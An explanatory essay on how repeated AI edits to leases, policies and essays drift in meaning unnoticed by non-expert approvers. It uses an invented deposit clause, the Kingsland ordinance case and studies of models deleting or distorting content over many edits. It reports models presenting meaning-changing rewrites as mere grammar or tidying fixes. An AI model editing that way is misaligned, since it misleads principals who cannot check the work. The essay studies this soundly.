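# How Small Wording Changes Accumulate in AI-Drafted Documents and Escape Non-Expert Oversight

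## Delegated drafting and the reader who cannot check it

Delegated drafting means having someone else write or revise a document and then approving the result. People have long delegated leases, contracts and policies to lawyers and clerks. Many now delegate them to a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, which writes text from plain-language instructions. An easily missed risk is that each round of revision can change the meaning slightly, so a person who approves every round may end up with a document they would have refused at the outset.

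Suppose a tenant and a landlord have agreed on a sentence about the deposit. Before signing, the tenant asks an AI system three times to tidy up the lease, and each time the AI changes the sentence slightly.

| Version | Deposit clause (invented) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | The landlord must return the deposit within 30 days, less the cost of repairing damage caused by the tenant. |
| Draft 1 | The landlord must return the deposit within 30 days, less the cost of repairing damage. |
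| Draft 2 | The landlord must return the deposit within 30 days of the landlord's inspection, less the cost of repairing damage. |
| Draft 3 | The landlord must return the deposit within 30 days of the landlord's inspection, less the cost of repairing damage, as the landlord determines. |

Each edit looks like a routine correction. Draft 1 cuts four words that a reader might think are unnecessary. Draft 2 adds a start date for the 30 days, which the agreed sentence never gave (most people would count from the day the tenant moves out). Draft 3 specifies who calculates the bill, which somebody would have asked eventually.

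Suppose the deposit is $1,500 and the tenant moves out on June 1. A week earlier, a pipe burst and ruined the floor through no fault of the tenant. A contractor would charge $900 to repair the floor. Under the baseline, the tenant gets $1,500 back by July 1. Under draft 1, the landlord can deduct the repair, so the tenant gets $600. Under draft 2, the landlord can put off the inspection until September 1, and the $600 is not due until October 1. Under draft 3, the landlord can price the repair at $1,500 and return nothing. The lease no longer protects the tenant, though deposit law in many places would.

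The edits also make one another worse. If the AI system had added "as the landlord determines" to the original sentence, the landlord could have set a price only for damage the tenant had done. After draft 1, the same words let the landlord set a price for any damage.

### How a language model edits a document

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, based on its instructions and all the text so far. It usually edits the same way. If someone pastes in a lease and asks for a clearer version, the model writes the whole lease again with the original in view. Unlike a word processor, it leaves a paragraph unchanged only if it generates the same tokens again.

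When a model regenerates a document to edit it, most of the effort goes into reproducing text that was already there. In *Copy-as-Decode*, Liu (2026) examined three collections of edits to short texts and computer code and found that a program could have copied 74% to 98% of the correct result from the original, line by line. Regenerating that text takes time and allows the model to alter wording that the edit should not have touched. Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in *HyperEdit* and call it over-editing.

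The severity of the drift depends heavily on the model. *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (2026) compared two models on configuration files, the structured text files that hold a program's settings. When asked to change a setting and return the whole file, the weaker model altered unrelated text 97.6% of the time. The stronger model rewrote the file faithfully 97.6% of the time, coincidentally the same figure. A person who regenerates a lease with a good model may therefore see no stray changes for a long time and stop checking for them.

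The alternative is to confine the model to a marked passage. OpenAI's *Introducing canvas* (2024) describes training a model to choose between a targeted edit and a full rewrite. Anthropic now offers a tool inside Microsoft Word that changes only the text the user has selected and can show its edits as tracked insertions and deletions. *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* recommends a stricter design, in which the model outputs only the setting to change and its new value, and an ordinary program makes the change. This worked every time in the tests. A looser design, in which the model writes a list of changes and a tool that tolerates errors applies them, put 14% to 20% of the changes in the wrong place without warning.

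A model that can make small edits won't necessarily make them. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) reports that the best models of early 2026 lost about a quarter of a document's content over 20 edits. The study also tested four models with tools for reading files, writing files and running code. They did somewhat worse with the tools than without them, and they still tended to write out files rather than make small edits. The setup was basic, and a better one might improve the results.

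Restricting edits to a marked passage, rather than allowing a full rewrite, helps the tenant less than one would hope. It protects the other clauses of the lease but not the one being revised, and all three edits to the deposit sentence would fit inside one highlighted line.

Asking a model for only minor edits does not keep the meaning safe either. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three smaller commercial models revise 2021 student essays about self-driving cars. One student had argued that America was perhaps not ready for the cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". A model told to fix only the grammar changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which is close to the opposite claim. It kept the conclusion that America was not ready but dropped the "perhaps". The new sentence is smooth enough that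 a hurried reader would miss that its reason now counts against its conclusion.

### The principal, the chain and the baseline

A *principal* is a person who must approve a document that someone else drafts for them. A *non-expert overseer* is a principal who lacks the knowledge to judge the document's effect. The tenant is one, as is a small employer approving a new leave policy or a charity trustee approving a grant agreement.

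A *draft chain* is a sequence of versions, each made by editing the one before. The *baseline* is the fixed version whose meaning the principal accepted, and later drafts can be compared with it. In the lease, the baseline is the first sentence in the table. A tenant who compares draft 3 with the baseline sees all three edits, whereas comparing it with draft 2 shows only the last one.

AI researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods by which people supervise AI work that they could not reliably judge unaided. The tenant faces this problem even if the AI system is no smarter than people in general, although the term tends to suggest systems that are smarter than their makers. Any housing lawyer could check the clause in a minute, but the tenant is not one and may have turned to the AI system for that reason. Laban and colleagues make the same point about delegated work in general,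 where the user may lack the expertise or time to review what the model changed.

A real case comes from Kingsland, Georgia, a city of some 20,000 people. In December 2025 its city manager, Lee Spell, found data center rules that officials in another county had proposed and told ChatGPT to rewrite them as a Kingsland ordinance. The council passed the result 3-0 in March 2026. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), which drew on Spell's chat records, quotes a council member who praised the work before the vote and said they did not know who had put it together.

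The ordinance assigned large data centers to light and heavy industrial zones, but Kingsland has no heavy industrial zone. It also let the city manager waive a cooling system requirement. Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026) reports these details and one from a second ordinance, on water backflow, that Spell had made in the same way. That ordinance set a $25 annual registration fee, which the city's water superintendent later said should have been a one-time charge. By May the city had decided that the data center ordinance needed more work and was considering a 90-day suspension, according to News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026).

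The fee is the most instructive of these. Every council member would have understood the word "annual", but spotting the mistake required knowing how the water department charges people. The council also had no baseline in the sense used above, since it had never accepted the other county's rules. A comparison with those rules would have shown what ChatGPT changed, but not whether the rules suited Kingsland.

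### Three ways the check can fail

The tenant approved three drafts and lost the deposit. Three different failures could explain this, and fixing one may do nothing to fix the others.

The tenant may not have seen the change. A deletion leaves no mark in a clean copy, so the missing words "caused by the tenant" are very hard to notice in a twelve-page lease. Tracked changes help if there are few of them. But if the model has regenerated the whole lease and swapped hundreds of harmless phrases, the one deletion that matters is hard to find among the other marked changes.

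The tenant may also have seen the change without grasping its effect. The margin shows "of the landlord's inspection" as an insertion, and the tenant reasonably thinks a start date is a good thing to have, but doesn't ask what happens if the landlord does not inspect. People who have watched deposit disputes ask this by reflex, but highlighting the change won't prompt someone without that experience to ask it.

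The remaining possibility is that the tenant understood the latest edit but had lost track of the original terms. Draft 3 clearly lets the landlord set the repair cost. Somebody has to set it, so the change looks like a small concession compared with draft 2. In that case, the tenant has forgotten that they originally had to pay only for damage they caused. Legal training offers little protection against this, since a lawyer who compares each draft only with the previous one could make the same mistake.

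In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs on political questions, gave them AI versions, and asked them to edit those versions until they reflected their own opinions. Participants edited the AI versions only 23% of the time, and most of the edits were slight. Separate readers judged the writers to be more extreme and more confident from the AI versions than from the writers' own words, although the writers had said they did not want to seem more extreme. In a follow-up, warning people that AI tends to distort opinions in this way did not reliably change how often they edited.

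These people were approving statements of their own views, which they know at least as well as anyone else does, so a tenant reviewing a lease would probably do worse. But little depended on the paragraphs, and someone about to sign a lease may read more carefully. The result about warnings seems more troubling for any safeguard, because a general notice that the text may be off doesn't identify which sentence to check.

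### How many people draft this way

About half of American adults now use AI chatbots, and roughly one in four use them daily (Pew Research Center, 2026). Kemp, in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, reported for Gallup that 52% of US workers used AI in their jobs in the second quarter of 2026. The most common use was writing or editing, which 51% of AI users did, so about a quarter of US workers wrote or edited with AI at work.

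Much delegated drafting is revision. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that writing dominated work-related use of the chatbot. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* gives writing's share as about 40% of work messages and reports that two-thirds of writing requests asked for changes to text the user had supplied. Each request for changes adds another draft to a document's chain of drafts.

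Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports that, in a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed Americans, workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with only minor edits. Light editing may mean that the output was good. The survey also found that for one worker in five, AI now handles some task that used to go to a colleague or contractor. Where that person knew the subject, the process may have lost a knowledgeable reader.

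In a survey of legal professionals described by NY Daily Record (2026), 49% named contracts among the things they draft with AI. Legal professionals can check the result, but the people in JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* mostly could not. Of 1,428 people in Britain with a recent legal dispute, 16.3% had consulted a chatbot about it, and they were less likely than the rest to have gone to a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%). Seventy-seven of them shared their conversations, which covered topics including tenancy deposits. One of the most frequent requests was to improve a draft the person had already written. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites two studies that flagged AI writing in over 18% of American court filings by people without lawyers.

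### Why contracts are a useful record

Almost none of these draft chains will ever be open to study, because they sit in private chat accounts and most people do not keep the intermediate versions. Steven Hsieh, who reported the Kingsland story, sent more than 150 records requests to more than 120 local governments. A handful sent screenshots of a few sessions, and only Spell provided a full history. Experiments can produce thousands of draft chains, but they cannot show what happens when somebody relies on the wording years later.

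Commercial contracts are much better documented. Companies and governments that borrow from the public have to publish their terms, and lawyers usually build a new contract by editing an old one. Archives therefore hold long series of related versions, which a researcher can compare to find the year a phrase appeared or disappeared. Contracts also bind the people who sign them, so a change in wording can have a financial cost, which is seldom true of an essay.

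Disputes provide evidence that an archive of drafts cannot, because each party has to commit to a reading of the clause and a court may have to choose between them. This happened when unpaid bondholders sued Argentina over the pari passu clause, a standard promise that debts will rank equally. The evidence is skewed, because nobody litigates a clause that never costs anyone money. Court cases can show that a small wording change mattered, and sometimes how much, but they are a poor guide to how many such changes remain unnoticed in contracts that nobody has yet had reason to dispute.

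## When a change of wording is a change of meaning

Most changes of wording are harmless. Nobody loses money if an AI system replaces "commence" with "start" in a lease. But an edit that looks just as small could cost a tenant their deposit, so readers need a test for harmful edits that does not depend on how different two sentences look.

### The situation test

A *meaning shift* is a wording change that makes a text permit, require or assert something different in at least one possible situation. To test for one, a reader looks for a situation that one version permits and the other rules out. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) applies this idea to scientific writing. One passage describes a mineral that holds "roughly 1.5 percent" water by weight, and an AI editor changes "roughly" to "exactly". If the true figure is 1.49 percent, the original is right and the edited version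 is wrong. The reader can run this test without knowing the true figure, because 1.49 percent only has to be possible.

The same method works for other pairs. If the effect disappears, "the effect will persist" is false, but "the effect may persist" is not. Finding one clean stream disproves "all streams are polluted" but not "some streams are polluted." The stronger claim might turn out to be true, but it is still a shift in meaning, because the author now has to defend something they may have no evidence for.

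Each version of a sentence fits a certain set of situations. Changing "roughly" to "exactly" shrinks that set, changing "will" to "may" enlarges it, and some edits remove situations and add others. In Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment on student essays, GPT-5 mini changed "upwards of 33,000" road deaths a year to "roughly 33,000". A toll of 32,900 fits only the new version, and a toll of 45,000 fits only the old one.

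The test therefore has to be run in both directions. Kaliutau's version involves finding a situation that the original permits and the rewrite rules out, which catches claims that have become too strong. But the first edit to the deposit clause let the landlord charge the tenant for the burst pipe, which the baseline ruled out. Someone who checked only whether the new lease forbade anything the old one had allowed could miss this.

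One situation in which the two versions give different results is enough to prove that the meaning changed, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it didn't. A tenant who has never had a pipe burst might test draft 1 only on a window they broke and a carpet they stained, see that they pay under both versions, and conclude that the edit is harmless.

The test also doesn't measure importance. Moving a deadline from 30 days to 31 is a meaning shift, since a payment on day 31 is late under only one version, but few people would care. How much a shift matters depends on how likely it is that a situation will arise where the two versions give different results, and how serious the consequences would be.

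### What an edit can alter

A *commitment* is what a sentence binds its author to. Knowing the main kinds makes it easier to think of a situation in which two versions of a sentence would bind the author differently.

| Commitment | Original (invented) | Edited | A situation that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | The work will finish in May. | The work will probably finish in May. | It finishes in June. |
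| Strength of duty | The landlord must repair the boiler. | The landlord should repair the boiler. | The landlord leaves it broken. |
| Frequency | The agent inspects monthly. | The agent inspects regularly. | The agent inspects every six months. |
| Scope | Tenants may keep pets. | Tenants may keep cats. | A tenant has a dog. |
| Precision | Rent will rise by about 3%. | Rent will rise by 3%. | It rises by 3.1%. |
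| Conditions | The charity pays the grant in June. | The charity pays the grant in June if it has the annual report. | The report is late. |
| Deadlines | The client must pay by March 31. | The client must pay within 30 days of the invoice. | The invoice goes out in April. |
| Who decides | The tenant pays for more than normal wear. | The tenant pays for more than what the landlord considers normal wear. | They disagree about a faded carpet. |

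Kaliutau's checklist also includes negation and cause. Changing "linked to" to "caused by" is a familiar example of the latter.

A single edit can change a claim in more than one way. One student in the study by Abdulhai and colleagues concluded that self-driving cars "will be more of a hindrance to society than a help". After GPT-5 mini revised the essay for grammar, it said only that the cars were "likely to be" a hindrance "in the near term". The revised claim would still be true if the cars caused trouble for ten years and then proved a great benefit, but the student's original claim would not.

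An edit can change the effect of a sentence it does not touch. If someone adds fading to a lease's definition of "damage", the deposit clause may cost the tenant more even though its wording is unchanged. Kaliutau found a similar problem in a rewritten passage that kept a sentence containing "always" word for word. The next sentence now gave an exception, so it was no longer clear what "always" covered. The test therefore has to apply to the whole document, which is difficult for someone reviewing one highlighted line.

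### The size of an edit and the size of its effect

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) gives this instruction from a set of test sentences: "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness." Changing "withhold" to "administer" reverses the instruction, so people with a possible heart problem would receive the drug.

A full paraphrase, by contrast, might read, "If someone in the trial says their chest feels tight, do not give them the drug being tested." Nearly every word is new, but the staff would do the same thing as before.

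A writer can usually reverse an instruction by adding or swapping a word, but has to replace most of the words to restate it faithfully in fresh language. Frias measured the overlap between two sentences as the number of distinct words they share divided by the number of distinct words across the two. The reversals had an overlap of about 0.72 with the originals, and the faithful restatements about 0.06. Frias used only 20 originals, generated with a language model's help, so real documents would give different figures.

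A reader who skims the short edits and studies the long ones may spend most of their effort on harmless changes. Small edits are not generally worse than large ones, since some only correct a typo and a complete rewrite can change everything.

### Hard cases

Vague words make the test harder to apply because people can disagree about whether a situation fits them. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a paper about checking text against a trusted collection, pairs a US federal grant rule with a rewording. Under the rule, grant holders "shall immediately inform" an official of significant developments, while in the rewording they "must also promptly notify" the official. If a grant holder discovers a problem on Friday evening and emails the official on Monday morning, the notice might well be prompt, but it is hard to call it immediate.

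This should count as a meaning shift, even though it's unclear exactly what "promptly" requires, because the edit turns the grant holder's weak case into a decent one. Replacing a vague term with a precise one can also shift the meaning. If a lease changes "reasonable notice" to "24 hours' notice", a landlord who gives 12 hours' notice of an urgent repair goes from probably complying to breaking the lease.

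Near-synonyms are harder still, because courts may disagree about whether they differ. Many contracts require a party to use "best efforts" or "reasonable efforts", which is a promise to try rather than to succeed. Adams (2019), in *Interpreting and Drafting Efforts Provisions*, reports that many people who work with contracts in the United States, England and Canada think some of these phrases require more than others. Courts in England and Canada have accepted that view, while US courts have rejected it with minor exceptions. LexisNexis' *Best Efforts, Commercially Reasonable Efforts, and Reasonable Efforts Provisions in Commercial Contracts* describes a more even split, with some states holding that "best efforts" requires more and others seeing no significant difference.

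Suppose a landlord promises to use best efforts to restore the heating within a day. The usual plumber is busy until Thursday, and an emergency plumber charges three times as much. If "best efforts" requires more than "reasonable efforts", the landlord may have to pay the higher price. If the two phrases mean the same thing, waiting until Thursday might be acceptable under either. The answer depends on the court, so anyone applying the test has to specify the court as well as the situation.

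Lawyers also disagree about what the courts should do. Adams considers a ranking of efforts unworkable, partly because it is unreasonable to require someone to do more than is reasonable. *Is This Really the Best We Can Do* (Thau, 2021) argues that a sliding scale is workable and that American courts should use one. Adams's blog post *Delaware “Efforts” Caselaw and Why It’s Irrelevant* advises drafters to drop "best efforts" and use only "reasonable efforts". That may be good advice for a new contract, but an AI system that followed it while tidying an existing English contract could weaken a promise that one side had bargained for.

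Another difficulty arises when a text leaves a decision to someone, because its effect then depends on a choice nobody has made yet. Suppose a policy allows leave "for a family emergency", and an edit changes this to "for what the manager considers a family emergency". No one would notice the difference under a sympathetic manager. The test still works if the situation includes the manager's decision. Say an employee's child is in hospital and the manager considers the stay routine. Under the original policy, the employee can argue that the manager is wrong about what an emergency is. After the edit, the manager's opinion largely settles the question, unless employment law limits it.

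### Intended, understood and legal meaning

"Best efforts" causes trouble partly because people use "meaning" for three different things. The *intended meaning* is what the author wanted to say. The *lay understanding* is what an ordinary reader takes the text to say. The *legal effect* is what a court would enforce.

A landlord and tenant who choose the words "best efforts" probably intend a serious promise, and most readers would take "best" to be stronger than "reasonable". Many American courts would treat the two alike. In those courts, swapping one for the other changes what the parties meant and what lay readers understand, but not the legal effect. Practical Law's *Efforts Provisions in Commercial Contracts* notes that even attorneys and courts use the terms inconsistently.

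The deposit clause can go wrong in the opposite way. Most tenants would see only a start date in draft 2, though it may legally allow a later payment. If a local law sets a deadline that runs from the day the tenant moves out, whatever the lease says, the edit doesn't change that deadline. But a tenant who trusts the lease may still wait months for money that is already due.

For a contract, the legal effect usually matters most, because it determines who has to pay. But the tenant's approval is based on their own understanding of the baseline, which is also the only meaning they can check without help. An essay has almost no legal effect, so the natural standard is what its author intended.

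### What AI revision did to essays

Abdulhai and colleagues tried to measure changes to intended meaning. They asked 100 American adults to write essays on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini, and the other 45 wrote without AI. Twenty-eight of the 55 used the model lightly or not at all, and their essays resembled the ones written without AI. The other 27 relied on it for much of the text.

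Another model, GPT-4o, classified essays by these heavy users as neutral 68.9% more often, in relative terms, than essays by people without AI. Heavy users also felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them.

The study does not establish that the AI system diluted people's opinions. The researchers randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how much to use it, and those with no strong view about money may have been happier to let it write for them. The researchers also did not record participants' opinions on the question beforehand, so there is no baseline to compare the essays with. The finding about satisfaction is more relevant to delegated drafting, because it suggests that people will accept a text even when they notice that it does not sound like them.

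The experiment on the 2021 essays does have a baseline for the AI revisions, which is how students revised the same drafts. Eighty-six university students had drafted essays about self-driving cars, received comments from an expert, and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with and without the expert's comments, using five kinds of instruction: general revision, minimal edits, grammar, completion and expansion.

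The models replaced far more words than the students did. On a scale where 0 means two texts use the same words equally often, the students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku, the model that changed the essays least, averaged 0.476 when asked for a general revision. This is evidence of heavy rewriting, which can still leave the meaning intact, as the drug trial example shows.

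### Why embeddings are weak evidence of a changed commitment

The researchers measured meaning more directly with *sentence embeddings*, which are lists of numbers, often several hundred, that a model computes from a text. Training encourages the model to give similar lists to texts with similar content. The numbers work like coordinates, so revising an essay moves it from one point to another. The AI revisions moved the essays further than the students' own revisions did, and in a common direction, into a region where there were no human essays.

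The difficulty is that an embedding mixes the commitments in a text with its topic, style and length. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, show why this matters. Imagine an embedding *e* with one part, *c*, for what the researcher wants to measure and another part, *z*, for everything else. The squared distance between two versions is then:

‖e₁ − e₂‖² = ‖c₁ − c₂‖² + ‖z₁ − z₂‖²

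The total squared change is 10 whether the commitments move by 1 unit and the style by 3 (1 + 9) or the commitments move by 3 and the style by 1 (9 + 1). Someone who sees only the total cannot tell a reversed argument from a more formal tone. The problem is worse in real embeddings, because ordinary training does not guarantee that commitments and style are separate at all.

Even under the "minimal" instruction, the models changed the style of the student essays, cutting pronouns by 31% to 56% and using 40% to 87% more adjectives. These style changes must account for some of the movement, but the distances alone do not show how much.

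A short distance between embeddings doesn't guarantee that an edit is safe either. Researchers often compare two embeddings, *a* and *b*, by their cosine similarity, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and around 0 when they are unrelated. The sentences about withholding and administering the study drug scored 0.96. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) traces part of the problem to the usual definition of similarity, which is based mainly on topic and leaves out negation.

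Frias tested nine embedding set-ups on 20 sentences. In all 180 comparisons, reversing a sentence's meaning moved the embedding less than faithfully restating it, but the reversals used few new words and the restatements used many. When Frias matched the two for word overlap, the reversals moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons, and the best embeddings could often distinguish reversals from restatements. So embeddings do capture something about a sentence's commitments, but in ordinary edits the change in wording tends to outweigh it.

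Essay length may also have affected the result. Hugging Face's *all MiniLM L6 v2* describes one of the study's embedding models as suited to sentences and short paragraphs. By default, the model ignores anything after the first 256 word pieces, well short of a typical student essay. If the researchers kept that setting, a reversed conclusion at the end of an essay might not have affected the result at all. They found the same pattern with a Google embedding model, though, so the cutoff probably does not explain the whole result.

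The instructions matter as well. The prompt for "minimal" edits was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which limits length but not how much the model can change. Without expert comments, this prompt moved essays about five to nine times as far as "Revise this essay for grammar" did, depending on the model. Adding the expert's comments to the grammar prompt roughly tripled its effect on the Google embedding for the two models with figures for both conditions. Those comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning, so the models had some reason to go beyond grammar.

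The students' revisions are also an awkward standard for judging AI revisions. In the first draft, one student was wary of self-driving cars but mostly weighed their pros and cons. In the revision, the student argued outright that society should not popularize them. This changed the meaning a lot, but the student was entitled to change it. An AI revision could stay much closer to the first draft and still contain a claim that the student would reject.

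The before-and-after passages are better evidence than the distances. One student wrote that self-driving cars would help the environment "as they would be electric". GPT-5 mini's grammar edit turned the student's assumption that the cars would be electric into a condition for the benefit. Another student ended by recommending better human-driven cars and better driver education. The grammar edit added a call for "continuing cautious, well-regulated testing of autonomous technologies". Both edits fail the situation test, and a reader can see this without using an embedding.

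The passages cannot show how often such changes happen, because the researchers selected them as illustrations. All three models are also much weaker than the best ones now available. Estimating a rate would mean checking many edits for specific commitments, as researchers have since done for inflated certainty.

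## How meaning shifts accumulate when AI edits a document repeatedly

Someone who asks an AI system to revise a lease 20 times gives it 20 chances to change what the lease means. How far the last draft differs from the original depends on how often the meaning shifts and on whether later shifts undo earlier ones or add to them.

### Four patterns

Suppose someone could score a clause's meaning on a single scale, with the baseline at 0, versions that favor the landlord above it, and versions that favor the tenant below it. Suppose also that each round of editing moves the score by 1 point.

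If a move is equally likely to go either way, the moves partly cancel out. Call them x₁, x₂ and so on, each either +1 or −1. After *n* rounds, the average squared distance from the baseline is:

E[(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)²] = n

Each move contributes 1 when squared, and the products of two different moves, such as x₁x₂, average to 0. The typical distance for these *undirected* shifts is therefore √n, or about 4.5 units after 20 rounds.

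If every move favors the landlord, the clause is 20 units from where it started after 20 rounds. Such shifts are *biased*, and even a weak bias eventually outweighs random movement. Suppose each round adds a random move of 1 unit in either direction plus a steady 0.2 units toward the landlord. After 4 rounds, the steady part comes to 0.8 units and the random part to about 2, so a short trial can easily miss the bias. After 25 rounds both come to about 5 units, and after 100 rounds the steady part is 20 units and the random part about 10.

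Shifts can also level off. A model that tends toward firm statements may change "may" to "will" in the first round, which leaves nothing to strengthen in the second. The wording then stays at "will" rather than returning to "may".

Finally, most rounds might change nothing while an occasional one does a lot of damage. Suppose each round has a 3% chance of altering a particular clause. The chance that the clause is unchanged after 20 rounds is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%, so there is a 46% chance that it has changed. In a lease with 30 such clauses, about 14 would have changed on average.

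This calculation assumes that the rounds are independent and that no later round restores the original. If the model sees only the latest draft, it is unlikely to restore a deleted condition, because nothing in the draft shows that the condition existed. In a long chat, however, the model may still be able to see the earlier drafts.

| Pattern (invented numbers) | After 4 rounds | After 20 rounds | After 100 rounds |
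|---|---|---|---|
| Undirected: 1 unit in a random direction each round | 2 units | 4.5 units | 10 units |
| Biased: 1 unit in the same direction each round | 4 units | 20 units | 100 units |
| Leveling off: each round covers half the remaining distance to a point 10 units away | 9.4 units | 10 units | 10 units |
| Rare large failures: a 3% chance of a 20-unit jump each round | 11% chance of a jump | 46% chance | 95% chance |

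Whether meaning shifts in one large jump or many small steps affects which checks will work. Suppose a reviewer compares each draft with the one before and flags any change above 3 units. The reviewer would catch a 20-unit jump immediately but pass twenty 1-unit changes in one direction, which also leave the clause 20 units from the baseline. A reviewer who used the same threshold but compared each draft with the baseline would flag the clause at draft 4.

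Edits that seem to cancel out can still do harm, because real documents have no single scale of meaning. If one edit lets a tenant keep a dog and another lets the landlord keep the deposit, the two may balance on average, but the tenant has still lost the deposit.

### What models lost over 20 edits

Laban and colleagues measured accumulation directly with a benchmark called DELEGATE-52, published in April 2026. It uses edits that a second instruction can reverse, which removes the usual need to work out what the correct document would look like after 20 edits. One task instructs the model to split a non-profit's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then to merge the files back into one in date order. A perfect model would return the original accounts, so any difference is an error from one of the two steps.

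The benchmark has 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, recipes, music notation and Python code. Most documents are between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens long, or very roughly 1,500 to 4,000 words. Each of 19 models carried out 10 round trips, or 20 edits. Every edit took place in a new session, so the model had only the current files, not the original.

For each field, the researchers wrote a program that breaks a document into its parts and compares them with those of the original. In a recipe, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers the score a lot, but rewriting 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms does not change the score.

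By the end, the three best models' scores had fallen by 25% on average, and the average fall across all 19 models was 50%. A 25% fall in score does not mean that a quarter of the sentences were wrong. The last column below shows what each model would have kept if every round trip had lowered its score by the same proportion as the first.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | After 20 edits at a constant rate of loss |
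|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 39% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 41% |

GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20. A tenant who likes a model's work on one revision has therefore learned little about how well it would do over many edits.

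The results also varied widely by field. On Python code, 17 of the 19 models kept at least 98% of the score, which the researchers treat as the standard for unsupervised work. Gemini 3.1 Pro met that standard in only 11 of the 52 fields. Documents written mostly in ordinary prose tended to degrade more than repetitive or highly structured ones, which suggests that leases may be especially vulnerable.

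Longer documents lost more of their content. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 kept 91.4% of a document of about 1,000 tokens, but only 59.9% of one of about 10,000 tokens. The gap was much smaller after two edits (97.3% against 90.1%). The experiment used lists such as calendars and playlists, so the exact figures may not apply to a contract.

Unneeded material had a similar delayed effect. The main experiment included related files that the model did not need for the task. Removing them raised GPT 5.4's score by 0.4 points after two edits but by 6.3 after 20. Pasting a whole email history into the chat along with the lease may make errors more likely. Giving four of the models file-editing tools lowered their final scores by about 6 points on average.

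Laban and colleagues also distinguished deleted content from corrupted content, which is present but wrong. Suppose a recipe has 10 ingredients, the returned version has 9, and the overall score is 70%. The missing ingredient accounts for 10 points of the loss, and the other 20 count as corruption. By this measure, deletion caused 70% to 73% of the loss in the weakest models but 22% to 27% in Claude 4.6 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. A second method, which labeled individual failures, showed a smaller difference between models.

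This makes a better model's errors harder to spot in one respect. A tenant who sees that a lease has shrunk from twelve pages to ten is likely to ask what was removed, but is less likely to notice a different notice period when the number of clauses is unchanged.

### Why the losses slow down

If Gemini 3.1 Pro had kept 96.8% of its score on every round trip, it would have ended at 0.968¹⁰, or about 72%. It actually ended at 80.9%, and the other models in the table also ended higher than a constant rate would predict.

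Repetition is part of the explanation. Most sets of documents had fewer than 10 editing tasks, so some tasks were repeated. In a separate experiment, Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 repeat a single task for all 10 round trips, and it kept about 87%, compared with about 67% for a mixture of tasks. An edit seems to do most of its damage the first few times, after which the document is in a form that the model can reproduce. The researchers therefore expect a chain of 20 edits without repetition to lose more than their main results show.

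Another likely reason is that some documents are more fragile than others. Suppose a fifth of documents lose 15% of their remaining content on every round trip and the rest lose nothing. After one round trip, documents keep 97% of their content on average. At a constant rate, that would fall to 74% after ten round trips, but the actual average would be 84%, because the fragile documents have little left to lose by then and the others are untouched. The fragile documents would keep only about 20% of their content, so a smooth curve for the average can hide a very bad outcome for a few people.

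Large failures follow the same pattern. The researchers called a round trip a *critical failure* if the score fell by at least 10 points. This happened to 6.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's documents on the first round trip. If the chance had stayed at 6.5%, 49% of documents would have had a critical failure after 10 round trips, but only 38% did. The 46% figure for the lease clause is likewise too high if 3% is an average over clauses that change easily and clauses that don't. It would be too low for a clause that is especially hard for the model to reproduce.

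When the researchers extended the chains to 100 edits, GPT 5.4's score fell from about 73% after 20 edits to below 60% after 100. The second half of the extended chain did less damage than the first, but all four models tested were still losing content.

### Microsoft's clarification and later tests

Microsoft, where Laban, Schnabel and Neville work, responded to the attention their paper received by publishing a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. The note describes the benchmark as a stress test of long chains with little human checking, not a measure of overall ability or of whether users got what they wanted. It reports a loss of roughly 19% to 34% for strong models, which matches the range for the top five, and an average loss of under 1% on Python.

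Microsoft also says that production systems can reduce the damage with repeated checks and software designed for a particular field. This is plausible, although the note gives no measurements. A program can easily confirm that a set of accounts has the same total before and after an edit, but confirming that a lease still gives the tenant the same rights is much harder.

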